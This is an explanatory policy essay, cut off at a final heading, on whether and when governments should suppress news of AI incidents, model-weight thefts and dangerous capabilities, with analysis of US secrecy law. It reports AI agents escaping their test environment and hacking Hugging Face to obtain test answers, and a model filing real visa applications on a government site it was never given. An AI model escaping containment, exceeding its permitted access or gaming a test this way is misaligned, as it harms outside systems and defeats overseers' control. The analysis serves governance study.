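# When should governments suppress disclosure of dangerous AI incidents or leaks?

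## What counts as suppressing news of an AI incident?

Governments can stop or delay news of a sensitive event by classifying it, seeking a court order, requiring secrecy in a contract, invoking export rules or asking the people involved to keep quiet. They have long done this with weapons, spying and accidents. The question of when they should do it with failures of artificial intelligence (AI) became pressing in July 2026. That month, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing them. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act on computer systems.

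News of the break-in came out in stages. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had found an intruder in part of its infrastructure earlier that week and had concluded that an autonomous agent system was running the entire attack. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had notified law enforcement and was still checking whether customers or partners were affected, but it did not know whose model was behind the agents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own, one publicly available and one unreleased, and that it had been running them with reduced safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The agents had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

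Alexander Martin noted in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that OpenAI had not said what data its models reached or how long they had access. It is also unclear when OpenAI knew. The company wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But Paganini (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, reported that OpenAI realised what its agent had done only after Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and the FBI had heard about it. Both accounts can be true if the team made its discovery after that.

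The record kept changing after that. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later corrected how long it said the campaign had lasted, its description of the datasets and its account of which third parties were involved. In late August OpenAI published a technical report. According to the summary in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and had also broken into some of OpenAI's internal systems. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers thought the probing went beyond what the company had described.

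Probably no US state law required either company's July statement. Arnold and Llerena (2026) say in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state AI laws arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report. Those laws place their duties on AI developers, whereas Hugging Face was the victim. It may have owed affected customers private notices rather than a public statement. Neither company's account mentions an official request for silence. The public learned of the breach because the two companies chose to publish and outsiders kept investigating, so the case is a fair example of how such news spreads when no government tries to suppress it.

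### The basic terms

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system, or the theft or misuse of one, causes harm or breaches the limits set for the system. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by an AI's misuse or malfunction. The theft of a company's model belongs in the first category, and the Hugging Face breach in the second.

A *control incident* is narrower. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight their operator put in place. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) The event counts whether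 or not anyone outside the company is harmed. If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving by planting instructions in a web page, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, so the event is an ordinary attack carried out through an AI, not a control incident.

A control incident can be undramatic and involve no hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which a model crossed from a test into a live government process. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

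A *near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. For example, an agent might find a working password for a system outside its test, but the operator shuts it down before it logs in. Some weeks before the July breach, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. No great harm followed at the time, but the agents had already broken a limit, so by the agencies' definition this looks more like a control incident than a near miss, provided the unauthorised access counts as significant. The distinction matters for secrecy because near misses have no victim who might complain, which makes them the easiest events to hide.

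A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model, such as finding exploitable software flaws, that could cause serious harm if someone misused it. OpenAI was trying to measure such capabilities when its agents got loose. A laboratory can also discover one without any harmful event, and whether that discovery counts as an incident depends on the definition used. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, a structured argument that it poses no unacceptable threat. They would then have to report to a government agency within 24 hours any event that weakens a claim in that case. Under this definition, finding that a released model can do something its developer had argued it could not do is an incident. Under the agencies' definition, it is an incident only if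 an agent has also broken its limits. Either way, the news may be sensitive, so a government could want to suppress it.

*Model weights* are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without the developer's involvement.

### Why nobody can undo the theft of weights

After the July breach, Hugging Face revoked and replaced the credentials the intruder had touched, making any copies the intruder had kept useless. Vendors can similarly ship a fix for a software flaw, but stolen weights have no comparable remedy because of how developers control their models.

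A company that sells access to a model normally runs it on machines it controls, so it can filter requests, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. A thief who copies the model's weights and runs them on other machines avoids all of these controls. The stolen copy keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove that safeguard with further training. The copy works as well as the original, and the thief can pass it on. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft, and police who seize one stolen copy cannot be sure it was the only one.

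OpenAI said in late July that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved in the breach and restricted researchers' access to it. Those steps work only while the company holds every copy of the model.

Large models need expensive hardware to run, and a stolen one becomes outdated as better models appear, which limits what a thief gains. The danger may therefore shrink with time, but neither the developer nor a government can take the file back. Arnold and Llerena list model theft among the events that companies should have to report even if no harm has yet followed. A government that hides a software flaw can publish once the flaw is fixed, but stolen weights have no equivalent fix, so a government that hides their theft would have to choose for itself when to disclose it.

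### Silence, confidential reporting, suppression and delay

People use "cover-up" for several different things, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

News of an incident most often stays hidden because the company itself says nothing, without any official being involved. The company may have decided not to disclose the incident or may not know about it, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. According to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly. In one case, an attack on the software repository RubyGems, two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's staff learned their AI was responsible only when an outside safety group, the Nightingale Collective, found it. Similarly, an Anthropic model under test sent a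 false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company did not detect this until late September. It told the department in early October, so most of the delay that the police complained about occurred because the company did not know. A law that requires companies to report what they find would shorten deliberate silence but do little when a company has not looked for incidents.

Confidential reporting means telling an authority about an incident on terms that keep the report from the public. NIST, NSA and CISA treat telling the affected parties, the government and the public as three separate practices, and a company can do any one of them without the others. Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public, and Anthropic reported its visa forms to the government before Hoefer and others wrote about them. A confidential report informs someone who may be able to act on it, and does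 not by itself stop the company, its staff or a journalist from speaking. If the authority then forbids them to speak, the arrangement is no longer only confidential reporting.

A government suppresses news of an AI incident when it uses law or pressure to keep information about the incident from people who would otherwise learn it. Combs (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment on the Hugging Face breach. That was not suppression, because the FBI prevented nobody else from talking. An order to Hugging Face to withdraw its notice of 16 July would have been. Requests are harder to classify. A company can in principle refuse one, but it may not feel free to do so if it sells to the government or needs its permission to export, and it may also be glad of an official reason to say nothing. Cases are also hard to count,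 because some court orders forbid people to reveal that the order exists. The absence of any visible order in the Hugging Face affair is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that there was none.

Delay is suppression that ends on a fixed date or after a set event, such as the release of a software fix. Companies do much the same voluntarily, as OpenAI did in July after its agents escaped through an unknown flaw in another firm's software. On 21 July OpenAI said that it had told the vendor about the flaw, but it did not name the product. On 28 July it identified the product as JFrog's Artifactory. The programmer Willison (2026) noted the same day that JFrog's release notes for a new version already listed eight flaws credited to OpenAI. During that week the public knew that there was a flaw and roughly what had come of it, but not the product's name, which would have told an attacker where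 to look.

### The four parts of a decision to keep a secret

The Artifactory episode was easy to judge because we know exactly what OpenAI held back, from whom, for how long and on whose decision. Every decision to keep a secret has those four parts, and arguments about secrecy tend to go wrong when they leave one of them vague. An invented case shows how the parts differ.

Suppose a company that trains some of the most capable AI models discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of an unreleased model that is very good at finding software flaws. The intruder used an employee's account and a flaw in storage software that several rival companies also use. Investigators suspect a foreign intelligence service. They have traced one copy of the weights to a rented server, which they are monitoring. Officials ask the company to say nothing about the incident.

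A request to say nothing about the theft of an AI model covers the fact of the theft, technical details such as the weakness in the storage software and the model's specific capabilities, and the names of the software vendor, the employee and the suspected state. The reasons for withholding these differ. Publishing the weakness before it is fixed would help the next thief. Publishing the employee's name could ruin someone who only lost a password. The thief already knows about the theft but may not know that the company has noticed, and that is worth keeping secret while the police are watching the server. Combining all of this in one request uses the strong reason for hiding one item to justify hiding the rest.

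Officials also have to decide who should not be told. They presumably want to keep the investigation from the thief and the weakness from other attackers. They cannot publish to everyone except adversaries, so the public loses the information too. But the rival companies running the same storage software are potential victims, and officials could warn them privately on the Monday afternoon. They could also brief legislators in a closed session. If the government leaves these people out as well, it needs a separate reason, because a private briefing is much less likely than a press release to alert the thief.

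The time limit depends on what officials are hiding. Secrecy about the weakness could end when the vendor ships a fix, and secrecy about the surveillance could end when the police seize the server or give up on it. If officials say only that they will release the news once the danger has passed, they have set no limit, because the stolen copy may stay in use for years and nobody will be able to say when the last copy is gone. By the definitions above, the first two arrangements are delays, and the open-ended promise is suppression with no time limit.

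Last, everyone available to make the decision has something at stake. The developer may fear lawsuits or lost customers. When OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse its breach, Fortune (2026) reported that it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That window excluded the warning signs OpenAI had missed in May and June, which its own report described. Officials have a similar conflict if, for instance, their own agency had cleared the storage software as safe, because they would be ruling on whether the public may learn of their mistake. A judge has less to lose but will probably hear only from the government, unless someone who wants to publish knows about the request and can afford to fight it.

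## What harm can publication do, and what harm can silence do?

Anyone deciding whether to keep an AI incident secret has to weigh the risk that publication helps someone carry out an attack against the risk that silence leaves someone else unable to prevent one. Both risks depend on what happened. News that an intruder has copied a model's weights matters to different people, and for a different length of time, than news that a model has found a security flaw in a web browser.

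### Information hazards

The harm that publication can do is usually called an information hazard, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom left out lies and propaganda because he was asking when accurate reports do damage.

Bostrom sorted the hazards partly by what the information consists of. A *data hazard* lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An *idea hazard* lies in a general idea, even without details. Once one country has shown that a nuclear bomb works, others know that one can be built, which makes them more likely to try and to succeed. An *attention hazard* can arise even from facts that are already public. An adversary has many ways of doing harm, so pointing out the best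 ones saves a long search.

Bostrom nevertheless thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. He wrote that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example was Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also observed that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He did not try to measure how often information does harm or weigh that harm against the benefits of knowledge, so calling a piece of news an information hazard means only that it could do harm.

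In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), then at Oxford, tried to weigh the harms of publishing AI research against the harms of withholding it. In 2019 OpenAI had held back the weights of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of fake news and fake reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics drew on the same field to argue that bad actors would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. To make this point, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published the result. Shevlane and Dafoe replied that nobody had checked whether lessons about software flaws applied to AI.

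Shevlane and Dafoe argued that publication makes little difference to attackers who would have obtained the knowledge anyway or who could not use it. It helps most those in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. The benefit to defenders depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it can be spread. Software flaws are relatively easy to defend against because a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. AI misuse more often exploits social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe cited criminals who had faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the way people recognise each other by voice, which no vendor can patch. They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often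 than publishing software flaws does.

Their argument concerned research papers, and it deliberately left out benefits unrelated to security, such as holding laboratories to account. Losing those benefits is a large part of the harm silence does after an AI incident. The software half of their comparison is also dated, because AI models have become very good at finding software flaws.

### A software flaw that a model finds

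Publishing an unpatched flaw gives attackers a method. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites earlier research showing that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude once it is public. Silence leaves users of the flawed program without the warning they need to switch it off or watch for intruders. The usual compromise is for the finder to tell the vendor privately and wait a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before publishing.

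That compromise works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, which used to be a fair assumption. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, quote as the traditional view an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. Researchers with similar AI tools have since started to find the same flaws. In April 2026 the Linux kernel maintainer who signs as greg k-h (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May Bagnall (2026) estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once. These duplicates come from people who report what they find, so they do not prove that criminals have the flaws too. But criminals can use the same models, and any flaws they found would be unlikely to show up in these reports.

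An embargo can fail before a flaw is fixed. Hyunwoo Kim reported a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag to the kernel's security team, which agreed to keep it secret until 12 May 2026 while developers prepared patches. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, an unrelated third party broke the embargo on 7 May. Kim then published before all the patches were ready.

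Even a vague warning may now give too much away. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays the account of a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch existed. In Bostrom's terms, the agents turned an idea hazard into a data hazard by supplying the missing details. This makes it harder to warn users without helping attackers. The product name that OpenAI withheld for a week in July would probably have been the most useful part of such a warning to an attacker.

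Some companies that look for flaws have responded by keeping them secret for less time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reported that the change applies from 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that others will find the same flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*.

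Vendors have not become faster at fixing flaws. In a sample of 1,417 disclosures from one large programme, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. When researchers or companies sent flaws in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats this as a queueing problem. Once reports arrive faster than an organisation can check them and write and install patches, finding more flaws need not make anyone safer. A 30-day deadline will therefore make some flaws public before a fix is available, which is the harm that the old 90-day deadline was meant to avoid.

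The data on attacks are more reassuring so far. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws attackers exploited soon after publication, the median time from a flaw's public record to the US government's listing of an attack had stayed at two to five days since 2022. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave mostly large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese firms that had no access. The share that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, and the number exploited did not rise. But most of these firms can fix their own code, so the result is much weaker evidence about small projects that receive hundreds of reports they cannot handle.

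### A dangerous capability discovered in testing

If a developer finds that its new model can do something dangerous, it could publish only that fact or also publish the method, meaning the prompts and tools that bring out the ability. The method is a data hazard whenever outsiders can already use the model or a similar one. The fact alone is an idea hazard, since it shows rivals and hostile states that a model can have this ability.

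The bare fact that Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws probably gave rivals little that they would not soon have discovered for themselves. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of these flaws, almost always without human help, and limited access to selected partners. Four months after those partners got access, another developer released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download. In a comparison that Lbath and colleagues cite, Anthropic found that GLM 5.3 built complete working exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Nobody can say whether GLM 5.3 would have come later if Anthropic had kept quiet. But Mosk reports that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for hacking. The ability emerged as the model got better at reasoning about code and working on its own, which every serious developer was trying to achieve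 anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe would have objected to part of this reasoning. They counted the chance that an attacker makes the discovery independently, but not the chance that another laboratory publishes it. If every researcher reasoned that someone else would publish soon, everyone would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow. GLM 5.3 was released by another laboratory, so they would not have counted it. A government can try to restrain several companies at once, so it does not have to reason like a single researcher, but it cannot restrain developers in other countries. Sytsma (2026) concluded in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI capabilities but may not contain them permanently.

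Silence about a dangerous capability deprives people of time to prepare. After the Mythos announcement, the chair of the Federal Reserve warned the heads of the largest US banks about the model, and the Bank of England began testing the risks to the financial system. Officials could have done some of this after a confidential report. But there are far too many software companies, hospitals and utilities to brief privately without the news getting out, so when that many organizations need a warning, governments have to choose between telling everyone and telling almost no one.

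How much a warning achieves also depends on the capability. People threatened by a model that is good at hacking can patch their systems, but those threatened by a model that can help someone design a dangerous virus may have no comparable defense. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, which removes the main way in which publishing knowledge of a pathogen protects people. Voters and legislators decide whether anyone may build or release such a model, so the public would still benefit from knowing that it exists, but not from learning how to make the virus.

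Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured a similar division, with general findings published widely and detailed scenarios reserved for trusted technical bodies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which outside evaluators examine a developer and nobody reveals even that the review took place. This minimises the risk of misuse, but outsiders cannot judge whether the developer fixed what the evaluators found. One compromise lets the developer block the findings but requires it to disclose the purpose and dates of the review, so that the public at least knows there is something it has not seen.

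### Stolen weights

Someone who has stolen a model's weights doesn't need any published information to use them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, listed only two things that a thief needs in order to run a stolen model without restrictions. One is computing power, which it estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The other is the model's basic design, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. But the thief learns from publication that someone has noticed the theft, and can then move the copy, abandon a server that investigators are watching, or use the model quickly before defenders adapt. Other criminals and governments also learn that a copy is in circulation, and some of them may try to buy it. If the announcement explains how the intruder got in, they can try the same method on other developers.

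A company can also lose the knowledge behind its models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND report, studied the theft of training techniques and design know-how. Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique may improve every model the thief builds from then on, but only if they have the computers, data and engineers to use it. Some techniques are so compact that an employee could give one away in conversation. After a theft, a company can disclose that a technique was stolen without revealing much, but describing the technique gives it to every competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that insights have a "shelf life", which ends when the technique becomes obsolete or somebody else discovers it. This can take weeks or years, and keeping the technique secret after that has no purpose.

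Silence about stolen weights harms other developers first. RAND judged in 2024 that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was not yet feasible, so if a state has stolen one laboratory's model, that laboratory's competitors are probably vulnerable too. Silence also harms whoever the stolen model could be used against. If the model is good at finding software flaws, software vendors would want to scan their own code before the thief does. Officials may not know about the theft either. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, warned that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about unreleased American models than US national security leaders do. A confidential report to the government would solve only the last of these problems.

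Keeping a theft secret in order to watch the thief's server is useful for days or weeks, but defenders could need a year or more to prepare for what the stolen model can do. An argument for secrecy that holds in the first week can therefore fail long before the danger has passed.

### A control incident

News that a developer's own agents got loose is of little use to an adversary. It may expose a flaw that the agents used, but the developer can withhold those details until there is a fix, as OpenAI did. It may also suggest that the developer's monitoring is weak, which would interest a spy. Most of the remaining harm is to the company, through embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers. Embarrassment is a poor reason for a government to keep the public uninformed, though Bostrom lists it as a hazard.

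A better argument for waiting is that early accounts are often wrong. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still investigating when it published its statement in July. Hugging Face later had to correct several details. A few days' delay can improve a first report, but a longer one mostly prevents outsiders from finding the mistakes. An independent researcher found mistakes when he traced the agents' activity back to May.

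Silence most obviously harms the owners of the systems the agents entered. Hugging Face could replace its credentials because it had noticed the intrusion, but an owner who has not noticed one depends on the developer to report it. Silence also harms other developers. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 4 August 2026) reported that models from both companies had escaped internal testing and hacked other companies. After the same kind of failure at two leading laboratories, a third would be wise to check its own test environment, and it can do that much better with a detailed account of what went wrong.

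Silence can also harm voters. A government can warn a victim privately and brief rival developers in a closed meeting, but it can't inform an electorate in private. In July, while the FBI was declining to comment on the Hugging Face breach, Combs reported calls for more transparency. To judge whether companies should be allowed to test dangerous agents on machines connected to the internet, people need to know how often the agents get out. If governments suppress the failures, the policy will look safer to the public than it is.

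### A simple model of when to stop keeping quiet

The four kinds of event differ in how quickly the secret gets out, how much harm secrecy prevents and how much it causes. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these factors combine.

Let q(t) be the chance that, on day t, the people officials want to keep the secret from have not learned it. Let h be the harm that secrecy prevents each day while they remain unaware, and b the harm done each day by not warning people. Silence is worth keeping on day t only if q(t) × h exceeds b.

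Suppose that q starts at 0.9 and halves every 10 days, that h is 100 and that b is 20.

| Day | Chance the secret holds (q) | Expected harm prevented that day (q × h) | Harm from not warning (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 90 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 45 | 20 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 22 | 0.20 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 11.3 | 20 |

The two sides are equal when t = 10 × log₂(0.9 × 100 / 20), which is 21.7, so officials should publish after about 22 days. There is still a one in five chance then that the secret is intact, but a one in five chance of preventing 100 units of harm no longer outweighs the 20 units that silence is certain to cause.

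The worthwhile period of silence is proportional to the time q takes to halve. If AI tools cut that time to 3 days, silence stops being worthwhile after about a week. If others instead rediscover a flaw at the old rate of 5.7% a year, q takes nearly 12 years to halve, and the formula gives more than 25 years of silence. That is absurdly long for a flaw that a vendor could fix in three months. The formula treats h as constant, but h drops towards zero once users have installed the patch, and the secrecy should end then even if nobody else has found the flaw.

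When somebody has already posted a model's weights online, q is 0, so q × h is 0 however large h is, and silence is not worth keeping even for a day. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irretrievably, and it noted that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Officials might still want to hide the weakness that let the thief in, but that secret needs its own estimate of q.

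The model treats the choice as all or nothing, although a private warning to the most likely victims can lower b a lot while lowering q only a little. It also leaves out that officials can publish later but cannot take back an announcement, which is a fair reason to wait a day or two when they are very unsure. But while they wait, they may not find out if the secret gets out, since a thief or rival who learns it has no reason to tell them. Some harms also cannot sensibly be measured per day. A developer may repeat another's mistake a year later, and voters who discover one cover-up may lose trust in every official reassurance. Other harms depend on what companies reveal. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, companies that lack legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they know, in which case officials never get to weigh the choice.

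The model's most serious omission is that officials estimate h and b themselves. Suppose the true values are the ones above, but an agency, embarrassed by its own part in the failure, doubles its estimate of h and halves its estimate of b. The model then recommends 42 days of silence instead of 22. Over the extra 20 days, secrecy prevents about 216 units of harm and causes 400. The agency need not be lying, since h is a guess about what an unknown adversary would have done, and b is harm to people who do not know they should complain. Outsiders could correct the estimates only with evidence that is itself secret. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns of the same problem in research, where an exception for hazardous information can become a cover for selective secrecy. It proposes that an independent reviewer sign each restriction, and that a public record state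 that the restriction exists and when it will be reviewed.

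## Which laws let a government silence an AI company or its staff?

If officials in July had wanted Hugging Face to withdraw its notice about the break-in, they would have needed a law that let them order it, however carefully they had weighed the harms. Legislators wrote most secrecy laws for soldiers, officials and contractors, who learn secrets from the government. An AI company usually discovers an incident on its own computers, and the government hears about it from the company or the news. In the United States and Britain, the government's secrecy powers usually don't cover information that a private company produced itself, while in China they often can.

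### Classification in the United States

The main US secrecy system rests on a presidential order, President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees classification, announced new appeal procedures under it in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

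A US official can classify information only if four conditions hold, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act. The official must have the authority to classify. The US government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The subject must fall into a listed category, such as weapons, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security. And the official must be able to describe the damage that a leak could cause.

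The ownership condition excludes most AI incidents. If an agent escapes from a developer's test environment, the developer's log of the escape belongs to the developer, and no official can classify it, however dangerous its contents. Officials can classify what the government itself writes about an incident or a model, such as an FBI assessment of who was behind a theft, or the results of the secret tests of models' hacking ability that Executive Order 14409 set up in June 2026. If a company's engineers find that their model can break into power-grid controllers, and government testers find the same thing a week later, officials can classify the testers' report, but the engineers can publish theirs.

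A company that runs tests for an agency under contract is producing information for the government, so the results can be classified. Information about an agent that misbehaved on a system its developer was running for the military would be an obvious case. Contractors and licensees who produce something they believe needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order also does not define "control", so an agency might argue that an incident report a company has sent it is now under government control. That argument is reasonable for the agency's copy but weak for the company's own.

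A classified briefing can silence people more effectively than any of the measures above. Suppose the FBI tells a developer's head of security, who has a security clearance, which foreign service stole the company's model. She cannot legally repeat this, though she can still publish whatever her own team worked out. But if her team already suspected the same country, she will have trouble proving that her knowledge came from them and not from the briefing. A cautious lawyer will then advise her to say nothing about it, so the briefing also keeps the company from disclosing its own findings.

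Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something new. A government list of AI incidents could be secret even if every entry had appeared in a newspaper, though newspapers could keep printing the entries. Officials must set a date or event that ends each classification. If they cannot name an earlier one, the default is 10 years, extendable to 25, which is a very long time given the pace of AI development.

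Officials, contractors and licensees who break the order can lose their jobs or their clearances. The order creates no penalty for a journalist, or for an AI researcher who has never had access to government secrets, so prosecutors need a statute to punish them.

### Nuclear data and patents

Congress has passed two laws that plainly cover privately produced information, both for narrow subjects. The broader one concerns nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* recounts that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued the army's rigid wartime controls on the bomb project and called the protected information Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* gives the definition: all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear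 material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition does not mention who produced the information.

Under the Energy Department's regulations in the eCFR, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that information produced by a private person with no government contract is Restricted Data. They must make the decision in writing and cannot delegate it. The department must then announce in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, that it has made a determination, but it need not give details, according to FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1045.90*. The general criteria for new Restricted Data include whether knowledgeable people already know the information and whether publishing it would help public discussion. If there is significant doubt, the department cannot classify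 the information.

This matters to an AI developer if its model can help someone design a bomb. When the developer tests the model on the subject, the prompts and answers may include weapon design details, and publishing those could be a crime even though neither the company nor its model got them from the government. The finding that a model gave dangerous answers, without the details, fits the definition less well. The Federal Register notice would also be an awkward way to keep that finding secret, because it would reveal that a private party had produced something worth hiding. Congress has passed no equivalent law for hacking or biology. A model's recipe for a dangerous virus or method for breaking into banks can be as harmful as a bomb design, but no US official can declare it secret because of its subject alone.

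Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive patent applications to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the agencies can renew it repeatedly. An inventor under an order can ask the government for compensation for the lost use of the invention, and faces up to two years in prison for publishing it. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals of old ones.

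AI companies can mostly avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by keeping their training techniques as trade secrets instead of applying for patents. An order under the Act could stop a company from publishing a technique it had tried to patent, but the Act cannot be used to hide a theft or an AI agent's escape, because neither is an invention.

### Criminal law and gag clauses

The Espionage Act of 1917 looks more threatening on paper. It makes it a crime to give "information relating to the national defense" to someone not entitled to receive it, if the giver has reason to believe the information could injure the United States or help a foreign country. The information need not be classified or belong to the government. Read literally, the Act might cover a memo about the stolen weights of a model that is good at hacking.

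Courts have read the Espionage Act more narrowly. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), the defendant had gathered facts about the American aircraft industry for Germany from trade magazines, correspondence and conversations with people who worked in aircraft plants. The federal appeals court in New York threw out his espionage conviction because the information was lawfully accessible and the armed services had not tried to keep it secret. Later courts have generally asked whether the government held the information closely. A developer's account of its own failure would probably not meet that test unless officials had already taken steps to protect the facts in it. Prosecutors have used the Act mainly against people with official access who leaked. The exception that worries publishers is the case of Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who pleaded guilty in 2024 to conspiring to obtain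 and disclose US defence documents.

The federal statute that most clearly covers a private company's secrets is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which punishes the theft of trade secrets. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets for the benefit of China. The Act helps a government that wants silence only if the company wants it too. An employee who tells a reporter about an AI system's covered-up escape is hard to prosecute under it, because the ordinary theft offence requires intent to benefit someone economically, and the espionage offence requires intending or knowing that the act will benefit a foreign power. Federal law also gives immunity to employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but this immunity doesn't cover disclosures to the press.

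The FBI can send a national security letter to a communications provider, without asking a judge, to demand records such as a subscriber's name and length of service. The letter can forbid the company to reveal the request if a senior official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. Since 2015, a company has been able to make the government justify this gag in court, and the FBI has had to review it as an investigation proceeds. The intelligence agencies published their yearly report on the use of these letters in April 2026, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 13th annual IC transparency report*.

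A developer that runs a chat service might well count as a communications provider, though nobody seems to have settled this publicly. Even if it does, the gag covers the FBI's request, not the incident that prompted it. If the FBI sent a letter asking who had rented the account used to copy a model's weights, the company could not reveal the letter, but it could still announce the theft.

### Contracts and testing agreements

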